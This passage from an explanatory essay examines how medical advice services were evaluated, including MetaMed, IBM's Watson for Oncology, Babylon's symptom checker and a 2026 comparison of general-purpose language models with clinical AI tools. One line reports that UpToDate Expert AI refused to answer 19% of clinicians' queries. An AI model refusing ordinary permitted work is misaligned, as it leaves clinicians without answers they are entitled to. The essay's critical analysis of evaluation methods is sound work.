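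The post also promised that MetaMed would find new treatments most hospitals had never heard of. It said that MetaMed was partly inspired by a woman who had lost a fingertip. Her hospital told her nothing could be done, but she read the literature until she found a researcher with an experimental therapy, and the fingertip grew back.

### Patients who found their own treatment

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who became MetaMed's vice president of research, gives three more such stories in *Personalized Medicine For Real*, her account of the company. The physicist Leo Szilard designed a course of radiation for his own bladder cancer. The computer scientist Matt Might analysed his son's genome to find a treatment for a rare disorder. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum found a personalised treatment for his father's cancer. Constantin describes the first two treatments as cures. MetaMed's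 founders hoped to do for many patients what these people had done for themselves or their families.

If the stories are accurate, they show that a scientifically trained outsider can sometimes find something useful, but not how often, because nobody counted the outsiders who tried and failed. Suppose that 10,000 scientifically trained people research a relative's incurable disease and 100 of them find a treatment that works. If half of the successes but only one in a thousand of the failures become widely known, the public hears about 50 successes and about ten failures, so roughly five in six of the stories it hears are successes even though 99% of the attempts failed.

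Joe Riley, the neuroscientist who refused leukaemia treatment after consulting AI tools, was also a scientifically literate patient who did his own research. His story became known largely because his son wrote about it. Most people who waste months on a wrong theory have no reason to publicise it, and some die before they can.

Even a real recovery may have another cause. Injured fingertips sometimes regrow under an ordinary dressing, and some patients with bladder cancer recover under ordinary care.

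MetaMed soon had a success story of its own. NHPR's *A New Kind Of Second Opinion* (2013) features Sandor Gardos, a psychologist who had seen 80 experts without getting a diagnosis. He said that only MetaMed had helped him. He was still ill but now had a working diagnosis and a treatment. His story is better evidence than the ones about famous scientists because it concerns the company's own work, but a working diagnosis may turn out to be wrong. Patients also tend to stop searching once something seems to help, so the last adviser they consult will usually look best. And a radio programme is unlikely to invite a client whose report led nowhere.

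### From intake to report

Clients first discussed their problem with a case manager, according to Pogorelc's *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*. MetaMed then collected their medical records and helped them decide which questions to research. According to press reports quoted on EncycloReader, a site critical of the company, a MetaMed doctor also interviewed the client over Skype for one to four hours. The reports also describe a network of about 40 people the company could call on, including physicians, chemists, molecular biologists, data scientists and librarians.

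The researchers searched the literature and checked the studies for signs of bias, such as funding from a drug's manufacturer or journals' tendency to publish only favourable results. After about two weeks the client received a report of around ten pages to read with their own doctor. The report might recommend a specialist, warn of a drug interaction or propose a further test. In very complex cases MetaMed offered to design an experiment on the individual client.

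MetaMed was expensive from the start. The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) gives a price of roughly $5,000 for 24 hours of research, which insurance did not usually cover. That is about $208 an hour, close to the $200 that VentureBeat reported for a senior researcher. A doctor's time cost about $400 an hour. NHPR reported an average bill of $3,000 to $5,000, although one client had paid $250,000. By early 2015 Frank was reporting prices of $25,000 for a literature review and up to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalised study.

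Doctors were more involved in MetaMed than the idea of outsiders correcting medicine suggests. Vassar told Pogorelc that medicine would always need physicians, though not to decide on diagnoses and treatments alone. MetaMed gave that job to mixed teams. Its staff page, *Our scientists, doctors & researchers* (2013), listed medical professionals and PhD students. Much of the early work was for doctors who wanted research on a difficult case or for a conference. Clients also needed a doctor to prescribe whatever the report recommended, and MetaMed offered to find a cooperative one.

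These arrangements probably made the service safer, but they also made it a poor test of the founders' idea. If a client recovered, the recovery might have been due to the statistician who read the studies, the MetaMed doctor who took the history or the new physician who carried out the treatment. To separate these contributions, the company would have had to record what each person proposed before they conferred.

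### The challenge on LessWrong

The announcement drew sceptical questions even from readers who liked the founders. One commenter on the *MetaMed* post asked for independently evaluated evidence that the company's method worked. The commenter also asked how MetaMed could recognise true findings without repeating the experiments if published findings are often false. A defender of the company replied without offering such evidence, and described MetaMed's product as a digestible summary of current research that was as fallible as the rest of medicine. That is a reasonable description of a second opinion, but it is a much weaker claim than Vassar's. He had told VentureBeat that he wanted to "humiliate" the medical system with a product that worked better.

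The most detailed criticism came from a statistician who had worked for hospital researchers and health insurers. He compared MetaMed's sample reports, including one on gout, with UpToDate, a service in which researchers in each field summarise the evidence and grade treatments. He found that UpToDate covered everything in the samples, and more than 90% of American academic hospitals already subscribed to it. This also weakens Tallinn's argument about reading time, since a doctor with a good summary does not need to read every article. A defender replied that UpToDate could not follow every obscure condition closely, whereas MetaMed would look for the newest findings on one client's disease. Three sample reports could not settle this, because gout is common and any advantage should have been greatest for rare diseases.

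The statistician also doubted that better reading would prevent many mistakes. He had reviewed the performance of California hospitals and found many alarming errors, but most were organisational, such as a drug arriving late or a patient not being moved to the right ward. He thought searching for rare diseases could itself do harm. A patient with an odd set of common symptoms is more likely to have an unusual form of a common disease than a rare disease.

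In another exchange, a commenter described a friend with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain whose cause is unknown, who had tried many treatments without success. The commenter considered a 1% chance that a new suggestion would help her optimistic. Someone else, citing past experience with people who had "tried everything", put the chance of finding something at 20% for the first $5,000 and a further 30% for the next $35,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of 20, so a record of results should have shown fairly soon which was closer. A third commenter asked whether MetaMed followed its clients to see if they improved, but nobody in the thread answered.

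### Two accounts from inside

After the company closed, Constantin and Mowshowitz each wrote about what had gone wrong. Constantin mainly questioned whether there had been anything for MetaMed to correct. The founders had expected to help patients whose doctors had failed them, but she recalled no case of a doctor giving an obviously wrong treatment, except when a patient in financial difficulty had moved to substandard care. She concluded that doctors do not often make plain errors in diagnosis or treatment. A company that wrote reports could not prevent mistakes that happen quickly, such as operating on the wrong leg.

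This counts against the founders' original idea, and it is more credible coming from someone who had helped to sell it. But it is weak evidence about doctors in general. People who could pay $5,000 for a report could probably also afford good doctors. A team with little medical training would also notice only the more obvious errors, and might accept a subtle misdiagnosis that a specialist would question.

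Constantin did think MetaMed was fairly successful at finding places where standard care lagged behind the research. In one of her examples, patients with pain in an amputated limb look into a mirror that makes the remaining limb appear where the missing one was. She writes that several randomised trials have confirmed that this helps, but that it had not become standard care. She also argues that many gout patients need higher doses of the drug allopurinol, and that people with subclinical hypothyroidism, a mild shortage of thyroid hormone, benefit from supplements.

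Such claims need checking too. A 2017 randomised trial of 737 older adults with subclinical hypothyroidism found that thyroid hormone did not improve their symptoms. Younger patients may respond differently, but the example shows how a well-read outsider can mistake a reasonable medical practice for a failure to keep up with the evidence.

She mainly regretted that MetaMed had tried to do too many things with too little expertise in biology and medicine. She now thinks it should have concentrated on rare incurable diseases, where genetic data matter most and patients and families are highly motivated. That would have required laboratory research of a kind MetaMed never started. She had also avoided contacting prominent biologists and doctors because she was embarrassed to be a layman, and later learned that experts often work with lay people who bring money, organisation and real curiosity.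 On this account, outsiders are most useful when they direct and support experts, which does not require outperforming them.

Mowshowitz was more concerned with the customers. He believed MetaMed had served its clients well, but acknowledged that he was biased and that "we will never know for sure". More than a hundred people had told the company they believed it had, or could find, information that might save their lives. Most bought nothing, and most of the rest chose a small project and haggled over the price.

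He wrote that the company took more than a year and over 40 cases to realise that clients judged a report by whether it looked expensive and seemed to contain enough work for the money, not by whether it would improve their health. One dissatisfied client had wanted something like a colourful, handsomely formatted packet, which they showed the staff. The packet was out of date and lacked the information the client needed. MetaMed responded by putting more effort into attractive layouts and into presenting grey-haired doctors who spoke with authority, hoping that clients would then accept the research.

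Mowshowitz concluded that people often want a symbol of good care more than the care itself. A less cynical explanation is that most clients could not tell whether a report had interpreted the studies correctly, so they relied on what they could see, such as a careful layout or a confident doctor. These are poor evidence of good research, but a client without medical training may have little else to go on. Economists call products like these reports credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot easily judge their quality even after using them.

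The reluctance to buy may also have been sensible. If $5,000 of research has a 20% chance of bringing relief, it is worth buying for anyone who values relief at more than $25,000. If the chance is 1%, that threshold rises to $500,000. A person could sincerely believe that MetaMed might find something and still decide that the chance was too small, and the company had no success rate to show them.

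Under either explanation, a company that spends its money on appearance will win clients from one that spends it on research, unless clients have some way to tell the difference. Sales and client satisfaction are therefore poor evidence of the quality of medical advice, and the dissatisfaction of some clients does little to show that MetaMed's advice was bad.

### What MetaMed could have recorded

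Some of the founders' claims would have taken too long for a start-up to test. Vassar told VentureBeat that a person who gathered all the relevant data could probably gain 10 or 20 years of healthy life, but confirming this would take decades. MetaMed could, however, have tested more modest claims with the clients it had.

MetaMed could have begun by writing down predictions. Each report could have stated the chance that the client's main symptom would be half as severe after six months, and someone could have phoned the client then to find out. With 40 clients, a 20% success rate would produce about eight successes, while a 1% rate would usually produce none or one. The chance of at least four successes is 97% at the higher rate and less than one in a thousand at the lower rate. Forty clients would therefore have been enough to decide between the two estimates on LessWrong, provided that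 the company had defined success in advance and included every client, even those who were angry or had stopped replying.

People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so they may improve even without it. A comparison group would have shown whether the reports caused the improvement. MetaMed advertised financial aid, so it could have awarded the aid by lottery and followed all the applicants, including those who didn't receive it.

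To compare itself with doctors, MetaMed would also have needed each treating doctor's plan in writing before starting its own research. If 30 of 40 reports had agreed with the doctor, only the other ten would have helped compare them. An adviser no better than the doctor would come out ahead in at least eight of ten disagreements about 5% of the time by luck. If doctors rarely make clear errors, as Constantin believes, disagreements about treatment may have been so rare that MetaMed would have needed hundreds of clients to make the comparison.

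Test results would have given faster answers. Suppose MetaMed thought there was a 70% chance that a blood test would confirm its diagnosis, and the treating doctor put the chance at 20%. One standard way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a positive test as 1 and a negative test as 0. MetaMed's error would be 0.09 and the doctor's 0.64 if the test came back positive, or 0.49 and 0.04 if it came back negative. The adviser with the lower average error over many such tests is the better forecaster, and a client with no medical training could do the arithmetic. A good forecaster of blood tests might still recommend the wrong treatment, so MetaMed would also have needed to follow its clients' health.

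Someone answering for the company on LessWrong said it would publish no reports, though clients were free to publish theirs. But confidentiality was not a serious obstacle to reporting results, because MetaMed could have published totals without identifying anyone. Calling clients after six months would also have cost little compared with a $5,000 report. Neither Constantin nor Mowshowitz gives a success rate in these accounts.

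### A failed company and an untested idea

The company's closure is weak evidence of whether the founders were right. A LessWrong commenter made this point in 2013, when others proposed to treat MetaMed's fate as a test of the forum's ideas about reasoning. He estimated that more than 95% of start-ups fail. Even if good reasoning doubled a company's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the company would still fail 90% of the time. On those numbers, someone who had given the idea a 50% chance of being right should have lowered that to about 49% after the company failed. Success would have raised it to 67%, but only if clients could recognise good research, which Mowshowitz came to doubt.

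The founders' idea also combined several claims. The first was that the literature contains better treatments than some patients receive, which Constantin's mirror example supports. The second was that people with little medical training can find those treatments. Her account gives some support for this too, although the thyroid example suggests that they will sometimes be wrong. The third was that doctors would be willing to carry out the recommendations, and the fourth was that clients would be healthier as a result. Only the fourth would have shown that the outsiders had improved on standard care, and MetaMed left little evidence for it beyond stories like that of Gardos.

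The lack of customers did hurt the company's chances of becoming good at the work. Tallinn said in 2015 that MetaMed had not handled enough cases to learn from its experience. Its researchers' work also did not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for acquiring skill, because they moved from one disease to another and the effects of their advice could take months to appear. Doctors also often have trouble finding out what happened to their patients, but a specialist sees the same disease many times.

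## Watson for Oncology and Babylon: two early AI advice services

MetaMed left hardly any figures on the quality of its advice. There were plenty, which the companies used as publicity, for IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors, and Babylon, a British service whose app advised patients about their symptoms. Both services have ended, and their technology predates today's language models. Neither was a general-purpose reasoner, because doctors built most of the medical knowledge into them by hand. But researchers still test medical AI in the same two ways, by measuring how often it agrees with doctors and by scoring it on exam questions and written cases.

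### How Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Watson

A hospital that bought Watson for Oncology entered a patient's details, and the software sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (worth considering) and red (not recommended). By 2018 it covered 13 cancers, and IBM said 230 hospitals were using it, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

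Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. These doctors decided what patient information Watson needed and which treatment it should then recommend. The software searched the literature only for studies and background to accompany that recommendation. Some users thought that Watson worked out its advice from the world's medical literature. A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care. It's Nowhere Close*, describes a doctor in Florida who told patients they were getting a "worldwide consultation".

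STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare Watson for bladder cancer. The group had to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist said that many of these decisions had no randomised trial behind them, but the group still had to assign the colours. Later sessions would add real cases from the hospital, but these trained Watson on the doctors' treatment preferences, not on which patients had lived longer.

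Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. He wanted to share that experience with doctors who rarely see a given cancer. A good imitation of a leading hospital could help a small one, and an imitation can even outperform the original, as Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians did by being more consistent. But researchers would have needed a standard other than doctors' opinions to find out whether Watson had improved on its trainers.

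### What the concordance studies found

Most of the public research on Watson measured concordance. Researchers entered patients' details and compared Watson's advice with the treatment the hospital's own specialists chose. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven gave full results, for 1,738 patients. The specialists' choice was green on Watson's list for 55% of these patients, orange for 29% and red for 10%. Watson did not cover the remaining 6%.

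Concordance was therefore 84% if orange counted as agreement and 55% if it did not. Most studies counted it, which makes agreement more likely the more treatments Watson marks green or orange. If six treatments are plausible and Watson marks four of them green or orange, a doctor who picked one of the six at random would agree with it two-thirds of the time.

On the generous rule, agreement was highest for breast cancer (89%) and lowest for stomach cancer (58%), for which Chinese and American surgical methods and guidelines differ considerably. It also varied between countries. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a study of how Watson affected novice and expert oncologists, collects these earlier results:

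| Country | Breast | Lung | Colon and rectum | Stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96% | 81% (colon), 93% (rectum) | not given |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| China | 79% | 97% | 89% (stage II colon) | not given |

Results could differ almost as much within one country. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology and clinical practice* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found agreement in 121 of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital, or 73%. Another Chinese study, which Zhou and colleagues included, found 66% among 149 lung cancer patients. That figure excludes 33 more patients whom Watson could not handle, and counting them as disagreements would lower it to 54%. The researchers also calculated that agreement would rise to 93% if Watson listed two drugs that Chinese doctors commonly use.

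Readers can learn little from the concordance percentage about who was right, because a concordance study scores a disagreement the same way whether Watson or the doctors gave the better advice. Zhou and colleagues describe an example of each. One patient had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill him, so the doctors, probably rightly, treated the infection first. In the other example, Watson recommended trastuzumab for women with HER2-positive breast cancer, a type that the drug targets. This was probably the better medicine, but many Chinese patients could not afford it and had chemotherapy instead.

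If doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients, a perfect system would agree with them only 80% of the time. A system that copied all 20 of their mistakes and made 20 more of its own would also agree 80% of the time, but it would be right for only 60 patients. High agreement therefore shows only that a system imitates doctors well, and low agreement may mean that its choices are worse or better than theirs. A Danish hospital that found agreement of about 33% decided not to buy Watson. That was probably prudent, but the hospital could not tell from the figure alone whether Watson's recommendations were wrong or just followed American practice.

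Survival is a better test. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review, reports two studies of colorectal cancer in which patients lived longer if their treatment agreed with Watson's advice. Departing from the advice may have harmed patients, but doctors also depart from standard treatment when a cancer is advanced or a patient is frail, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they receive. The review raises this problem for advanced disease. Researchers could have avoided it by randomly assigning patients to the doctor's choice or Watson's when the two disagreed, as Hooper and colleagues proposed for diagnostic tests, but none of the nine studies in the meta-analysis was a randomised trial.

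STAT found in 2017 that IBM had run no clinical trial of Watson for Oncology, and all but one of the studies came from paying customers or had IBM staff among their authors. IBM replied that it had presented data at conferences and in peer-reviewed journals, and its executives said that studies of the effect on patients were under way. Andrew Norden, who had just left IBM as a deputy health chief, asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is poor because nearly everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, which makes the benefit obvious. Two cancer treatments may differ by a few months of survival in some patients, and nobody can see that difference without counting outcomes.

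### The internal slides and the end of the product

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM a year earlier. The slides referred to "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (quoted in Morris 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). In one example, a 65-year-old man was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding (Engadget, *IBM's Watson reportedly created unsafe cancer treatment plans*).

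According to *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the slides attributed the problem to Watson's training. Engineers and doctors had trained it on a small number of invented cases instead of real patient data, and on the opinions of a few specialists instead of guidelines or evidence. IBM had told customers that the advice was based on data from real patients. STAT reported no deaths from using Watson. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought the product partly for marketing and could not use it "for most cases".

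IBM answered that it had improved the software in response to clients and new evidence, with 11 releases in the past year. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the documents showed a robust development process, and that Watson offered safe options but the treating doctor had to decide. The point about the doctor is fair, since a doctor would probably notice that a patient was bleeding. But it also means that the service's safety depended on the experts it was supposed to help, and small hospitals with few specialists relied on its advice most heavily.

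The slides date from the summer of 2017, when researchers were presenting favourable concordance results at a major cancer conference. The slides and the results are consistent, because a concordance rate counts a dangerous recommendation the same as a harmless difference in preference. In the Indian breast cancer study of 638 patients, 93% agreement still left about 45 disagreements. A hospital that wanted to know whether Watson was safe needed someone to read those cases.

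IBM sold much of its health business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners, in January 2022. AIwire's *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors* (2022) does not include Watson for Oncology in its list of the main assets sold. The unit reportedly had revenue of $1 billion a year but no profit, and it sold many products besides cancer advice, so its finances are weak evidence about the quality of Watson's recommendations. Before the sale, MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, had shelved a separate Watson project that had cost $60 million, amid allegations of overspending and mismanagement. Clinical problems did hurt Watson for Oncology commercially. Doctors complained that its advice repeated what they already knew, suited American patients best and fell behind when guidelines changed.

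### Babylon's exam score

Ali Parsa founded Babylon in London in 2013. The company sold video consultations with doctors. Its app included a symptom checker that asked patients questions and told them what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. In 2017 the National Health Service tried a Babylon-backed app alongside its 111 advice line, and the app completed more than 9,700 triages. NHS patients could also register with GP at Hand, a general practice that worked mainly through Babylon's app.

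The version that Babylon tested in 2018 was a network of probabilities linking risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The frequency of each disease came from population statistics where they existed, and doctors estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. The software used a patient's answers to calculate the most likely diseases and choose the next question that would best distinguish between them. For triage, it multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm that a given delay would cause, added up the results, and included a penalty for sending people to urgent care unnecessarily. For example, if a patient has a 2% chance of a heart attack, and delaying treatment for a heart attack would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of waiting is 20 units. With a penalty of 10 units for an emergency visit, the software would recommend the visit, but it would not if the chance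 were 0.5%. Fixed rules overrode this calculation for especially alarming symptoms.

In June 2018 Babylon announced that this software had scored 81% on diagnostic questions like those in the final exam for British general practitioners (GPs). The announcement, carried in Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*, compared that score with the average pass mark over the previous five years, which was 72%. The pass mark is the minimum a trainee needs, not the average trainee's score, and most candidates who pass do better.

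The Royal College of General Practitioners does not publish past papers, so Babylon chose its own questions from the college's public samples and from commercial revision books. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the company's research paper, reports results for two sets of questions. In the first, the software received all the facts and had the right condition among its top three suggestions in 13 of 15 cases (87%). In the second, it had to ask for the facts and succeeded in 27 of 36 cases (75%). The announced 81% appears to be the average of those two percentages. Counting every question equally gives 40 out of 51, or 78%. Even if the questions had been a random sample, 40 out of 51 would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 65% to 88%, which includes the pass mark.

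Allowing three guesses made a large difference. Babylon also tested the software on 30 cases from an earlier study of symptom checkers. With three guesses, the software found the right condition in 29 cases (97%), ahead of three doctors' average of 90%. With one guess, it found the right condition in 21 (70%), behind the doctors' average of 75%. Babylon gave no one-guess score for the exam questions. If candidates in the real exam had to give a single answer, the software might well have fallen below the pass mark under the same rule.

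The paper was more careful than the announcement, acknowledging that the exam tests many other skills and that the result did not show the software could pass. At the other extreme, BloombergQuint quotes Martin Marshall, vice chairman of the Royal College of General Practitioners, as saying that no app "will ever be able to do what a GP does". His prediction covered all future software and did not identify a fault in the test.

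### Seven doctors and 100 acted patients

The main experiment in Babylon's paper compared the software with seven GPs. Independent doctors wrote 100 cases, other GPs played the patients, and the software and some of the seven GPs assessed each case. The software included the right disease in its list of possible diagnoses in 80% of cases, compared with an average of 84% for the doctors. An independent judge rated triage advice as safe if it was at least as urgent as the judge thought necessary. The software's advice was safe in 97% of cases, compared with 93% for the doctors. Telling every patient to call an ambulance would score 100% on this measure, so the judge also recorded whether the advice was excessive. The software and the doctors were almost equal, at about 90%, when advice had to be both safe and not excessive.

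Babylon limited the test cases to conditions already in its software's network, which excluded skin diseases, pregnancy and children. Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, objected in *Paper Review* (Coiera, 2018) that the doctors could not likewise exclude cases they were bad at. Such exclusions can raise a score considerably. If software covers the diseases of 80% of patients and diagnoses 90% of those patients correctly, it scores 90% on the selected cases but is right for only 72% of all patients. The seven doctors also had to pick their diagnoses from Babylon's list, so that the judge could not tell their answers from the software's. The researchers thought this probably helped the doctors find the right disease but prevented them from giving fuller answers.

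The result also depended on which doctors took part. One GP, "Doctor B", saw 78 cases, while most of the others saw about 50, and found the right disease in only 64% of them. Coiera noticed that without Doctor B, the remaining doctors beat the software on every measure of diagnosis. Babylon replied that Doctor B was a registered GP who treated real patients, and that the software still performed about as well as two of the others. The reply is reasonable, because removing a participant for scoring badly would bias the result towards the doctors, but a sample of seven doctors is too small if one of them can change the outcome.

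Three raters judged the overall quality of the lists produced by Babylon's software and by seven doctors. Babylon's researchers described the software as comparable to the doctors according to two of the raters, because its scores fell within the doctors' range. With both raters, only Doctor B scored lower than the software. The independent judge found 83% of the software's lists acceptable or better, and one of two GPs on Babylon's staff gave the software 53%. The other staff GP gave it 52%, below all seven doctors. The researchers then adjusted the software to give shorter lists, and the staff GPs' ratings improved markedly. Shorter lists may well be better, but the company made the change after seeing the ratings, and the doctors had no similar chance to revise their lists.

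The announcement also reported a more favorable result for the software when diseases were weighted by how common they are. On this measure, the software was 98% accurate, while the doctors ranged from 52% to 99%. The doctor who scored 52% had an unweighted score of 81%. The weighted score was 29 percentage points lower because this doctor had missed one very common condition.

### The Lancet letter and Babylon's replies

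In November 2018 *The Lancet* published *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter by Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018). Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018) quotes the letter's conclusion that the study gave no convincing evidence that Babylon's system could beat doctors "in any realistic situation", and that the system might do significantly worse. Hamish Fraser, a doctor and informatics researcher, had earlier tested several symptom checkers for *Wired UK*. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) reports that Babylon's was the worst of them at identifying common illnesses, including asthma and shingles.

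One of the letter's main objections was that doctors had played the patients. A GP understands the question and knows which details matter, but a frightened patient may not. The three critics credited Babylon with publishing a fairly detailed description of its system, and they thought the system might be somewhat better than the average symptom checker. Postelnicu's *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* reports that they also called for regulation, because companies otherwise have little incentive to support independent evaluation.

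Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, thanked them and replied that the paper was a pilot study, that it had itself called for larger studies with real patients, and that the company had never meant to claim superiority "in natural settings". His description of the paper was accurate, but at the launch Parsa had promised people everywhere free advice on a par with "top-rated practicing clinicians". The company also told *The Times* that four in five users gave it five stars. However, clients' satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of medical advice, as MetaMed discovered.

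*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed version of the paper, left out the exam questions. It added ranges of uncertainty for the doctors' averages, and the software's score for finding the right disease lay within the doctors' range. The independent judge's safety rating for the software, 97%, was just above the doctors' range of 90% to 97%. But that range covered only the variation between doctors, and the software's score, based on 100 cases, was also uncertain by several percentage points.

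Competitors tested one another in the same way. Ada Health (2020) led a comparison of eight symptom checkers, including its own and Babylon's, and reported that only a few came close to GPs. Peer review can catch mistakes in such a study, but reviewers see only the cases and scoring rules that the company chose. An outside body could remove most of these doubts, at little extra cost, by drawing the cases at random and fixing the scoring rules before anyone saw the results.

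### Babylon's collapse

By 2019, people had used Babylon's symptom checker more than 1.7 million times, according to Undark. The company listed its shares in New York in 2021 and expanded quickly in the United States, where it took fixed payments for patients and had to cover the cost of their care. It never made a profit. Its American business filed for bankruptcy in August 2023, and its British business went into administration within weeks.

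Babylon's bankruptcy had mainly financial causes. Even if its software gives good advice, a company can lose money on fixed payments because it priced them badly or because its patients are sicker than it expected. Poor triage could have added to the bills by sending patients to hospital unnecessarily, but the bankruptcy is not evidence that it did. Judging the app's advice would have required tracking what happened to the patients who took it.

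## General-purpose models against specialised clinical AI tools

Companies that sell AI advice to doctors can now adapt a large language model to clinical work instead of building in medical knowledge by hand, as the makers of Watson for Oncology and Babylon's symptom checker did. Doctors can also ask a general-purpose model directly. In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study in which three general-purpose models outscored two well-known clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence called for the study to be retracted. Several other studies have found that specialised tools performed better.

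### What specialisation adds to a language model

Many clinical tools use retrieval-augmented generation. When a doctor asks a question, the software searches a selected collection of medical sources for relevant passages. It then gives the passages and the question to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenEvidence as working this way, with sources that include journal articles and US drug labels.

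Retrieval can supply facts published after the model's training ended, and it lets the doctor check a claim against its source. According to *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, retrieval can also reduce fabricated answers and help small models perform as well as much larger ones. A leading model probably gains less, because its training may already have covered what the search would find.

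A search can also make answers worse. If it returns passages that don't quite fit the question, the model may rely on them even when it would have answered correctly without them. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* tested how searching a collection of about 70,000 documents affected answers to 100 consumer questions about eye health. Healthcare professionals gave the answers produced with search higher average ratings for citing evidence (2.48, up from 1.86), which can make answers easier to check, but lower ones for accuracy (3.23, down from 3.52).

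The *Nature Medicine* study did not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the general-purpose models could also search the web and the designs of the two clinical tools are secret. A clinical tool could perform worse because its search results lead the model to wrong answers, because the underlying model is older or smaller, or because the product presents good information badly.

### The three tests in *Nature Medicine*

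Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared the two tools with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores on two public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench. The paper's *Peer Review File* reports the scores on a new set of real clinical queries. The researchers also used those queries to test Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results.

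| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items, out of 100) | Real clinical queries (100, rated 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

MedQA uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and measures whether a system can pick the right answer when the question already contains the relevant facts. Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. By September 2026 a newer OpenEvidence model, Darwin, had scored 100%, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

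HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, measures how well each of a system's replies meets criteria that physicians wrote. Every general-purpose model scored at least 14 points higher than both clinical tools, but AI models graded the replies.

The real queries came from clinicians at NYU Langone, who had typed them into the hospital's secure version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them, with three rating each answer. The physicians agreed only weakly about individual answers, but all 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Google's free search summary did about as well as the clinical tools.

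Like other process measures, these ratings depended partly on presentation. OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity. If the overall score is a simple average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. If its clarity score had matched that average, its overall gap to Claude would have been about half as large.

The physicians' comments suggest that the problems went beyond layout. Raters could explain their low scores, and the researchers sorted 101 of these explanations by type of error. OpenEvidence drew 13 complaints about disorganised answers, but also 12 about missing safety-critical information, compared with two to four for each general-purpose model. UpToDate Expert AI drew about as many complaints as GPT or Claude, but it refused to answer 19% of the queries. The systems did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged harmful content or invented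 facts, though 100 queries are too few to compare the systems on rare dangers.

### What changed in peer review

The first version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025), had weaker evidence. It compared the two tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on MedQA and HealthBench, and no physicians rated the answers.

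One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. Models from one company may share a style that the company's benchmark rewards. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but these three models were also being evaluated. When the reviewer pointed this out, the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

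The general-purpose models might also have seen the test questions during training, because MedQA and HealthBench are public. The researchers added the real clinical queries partly to answer this objection. Those queries were unpublished, and the general-purpose models still performed better on them, so memorised answers cannot explain the whole result. But an unpublished test is harder for outsiders to check. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers released sample queries and the scoring rubric but not the full set, and that UpToDate called the sample "non-reproducible".

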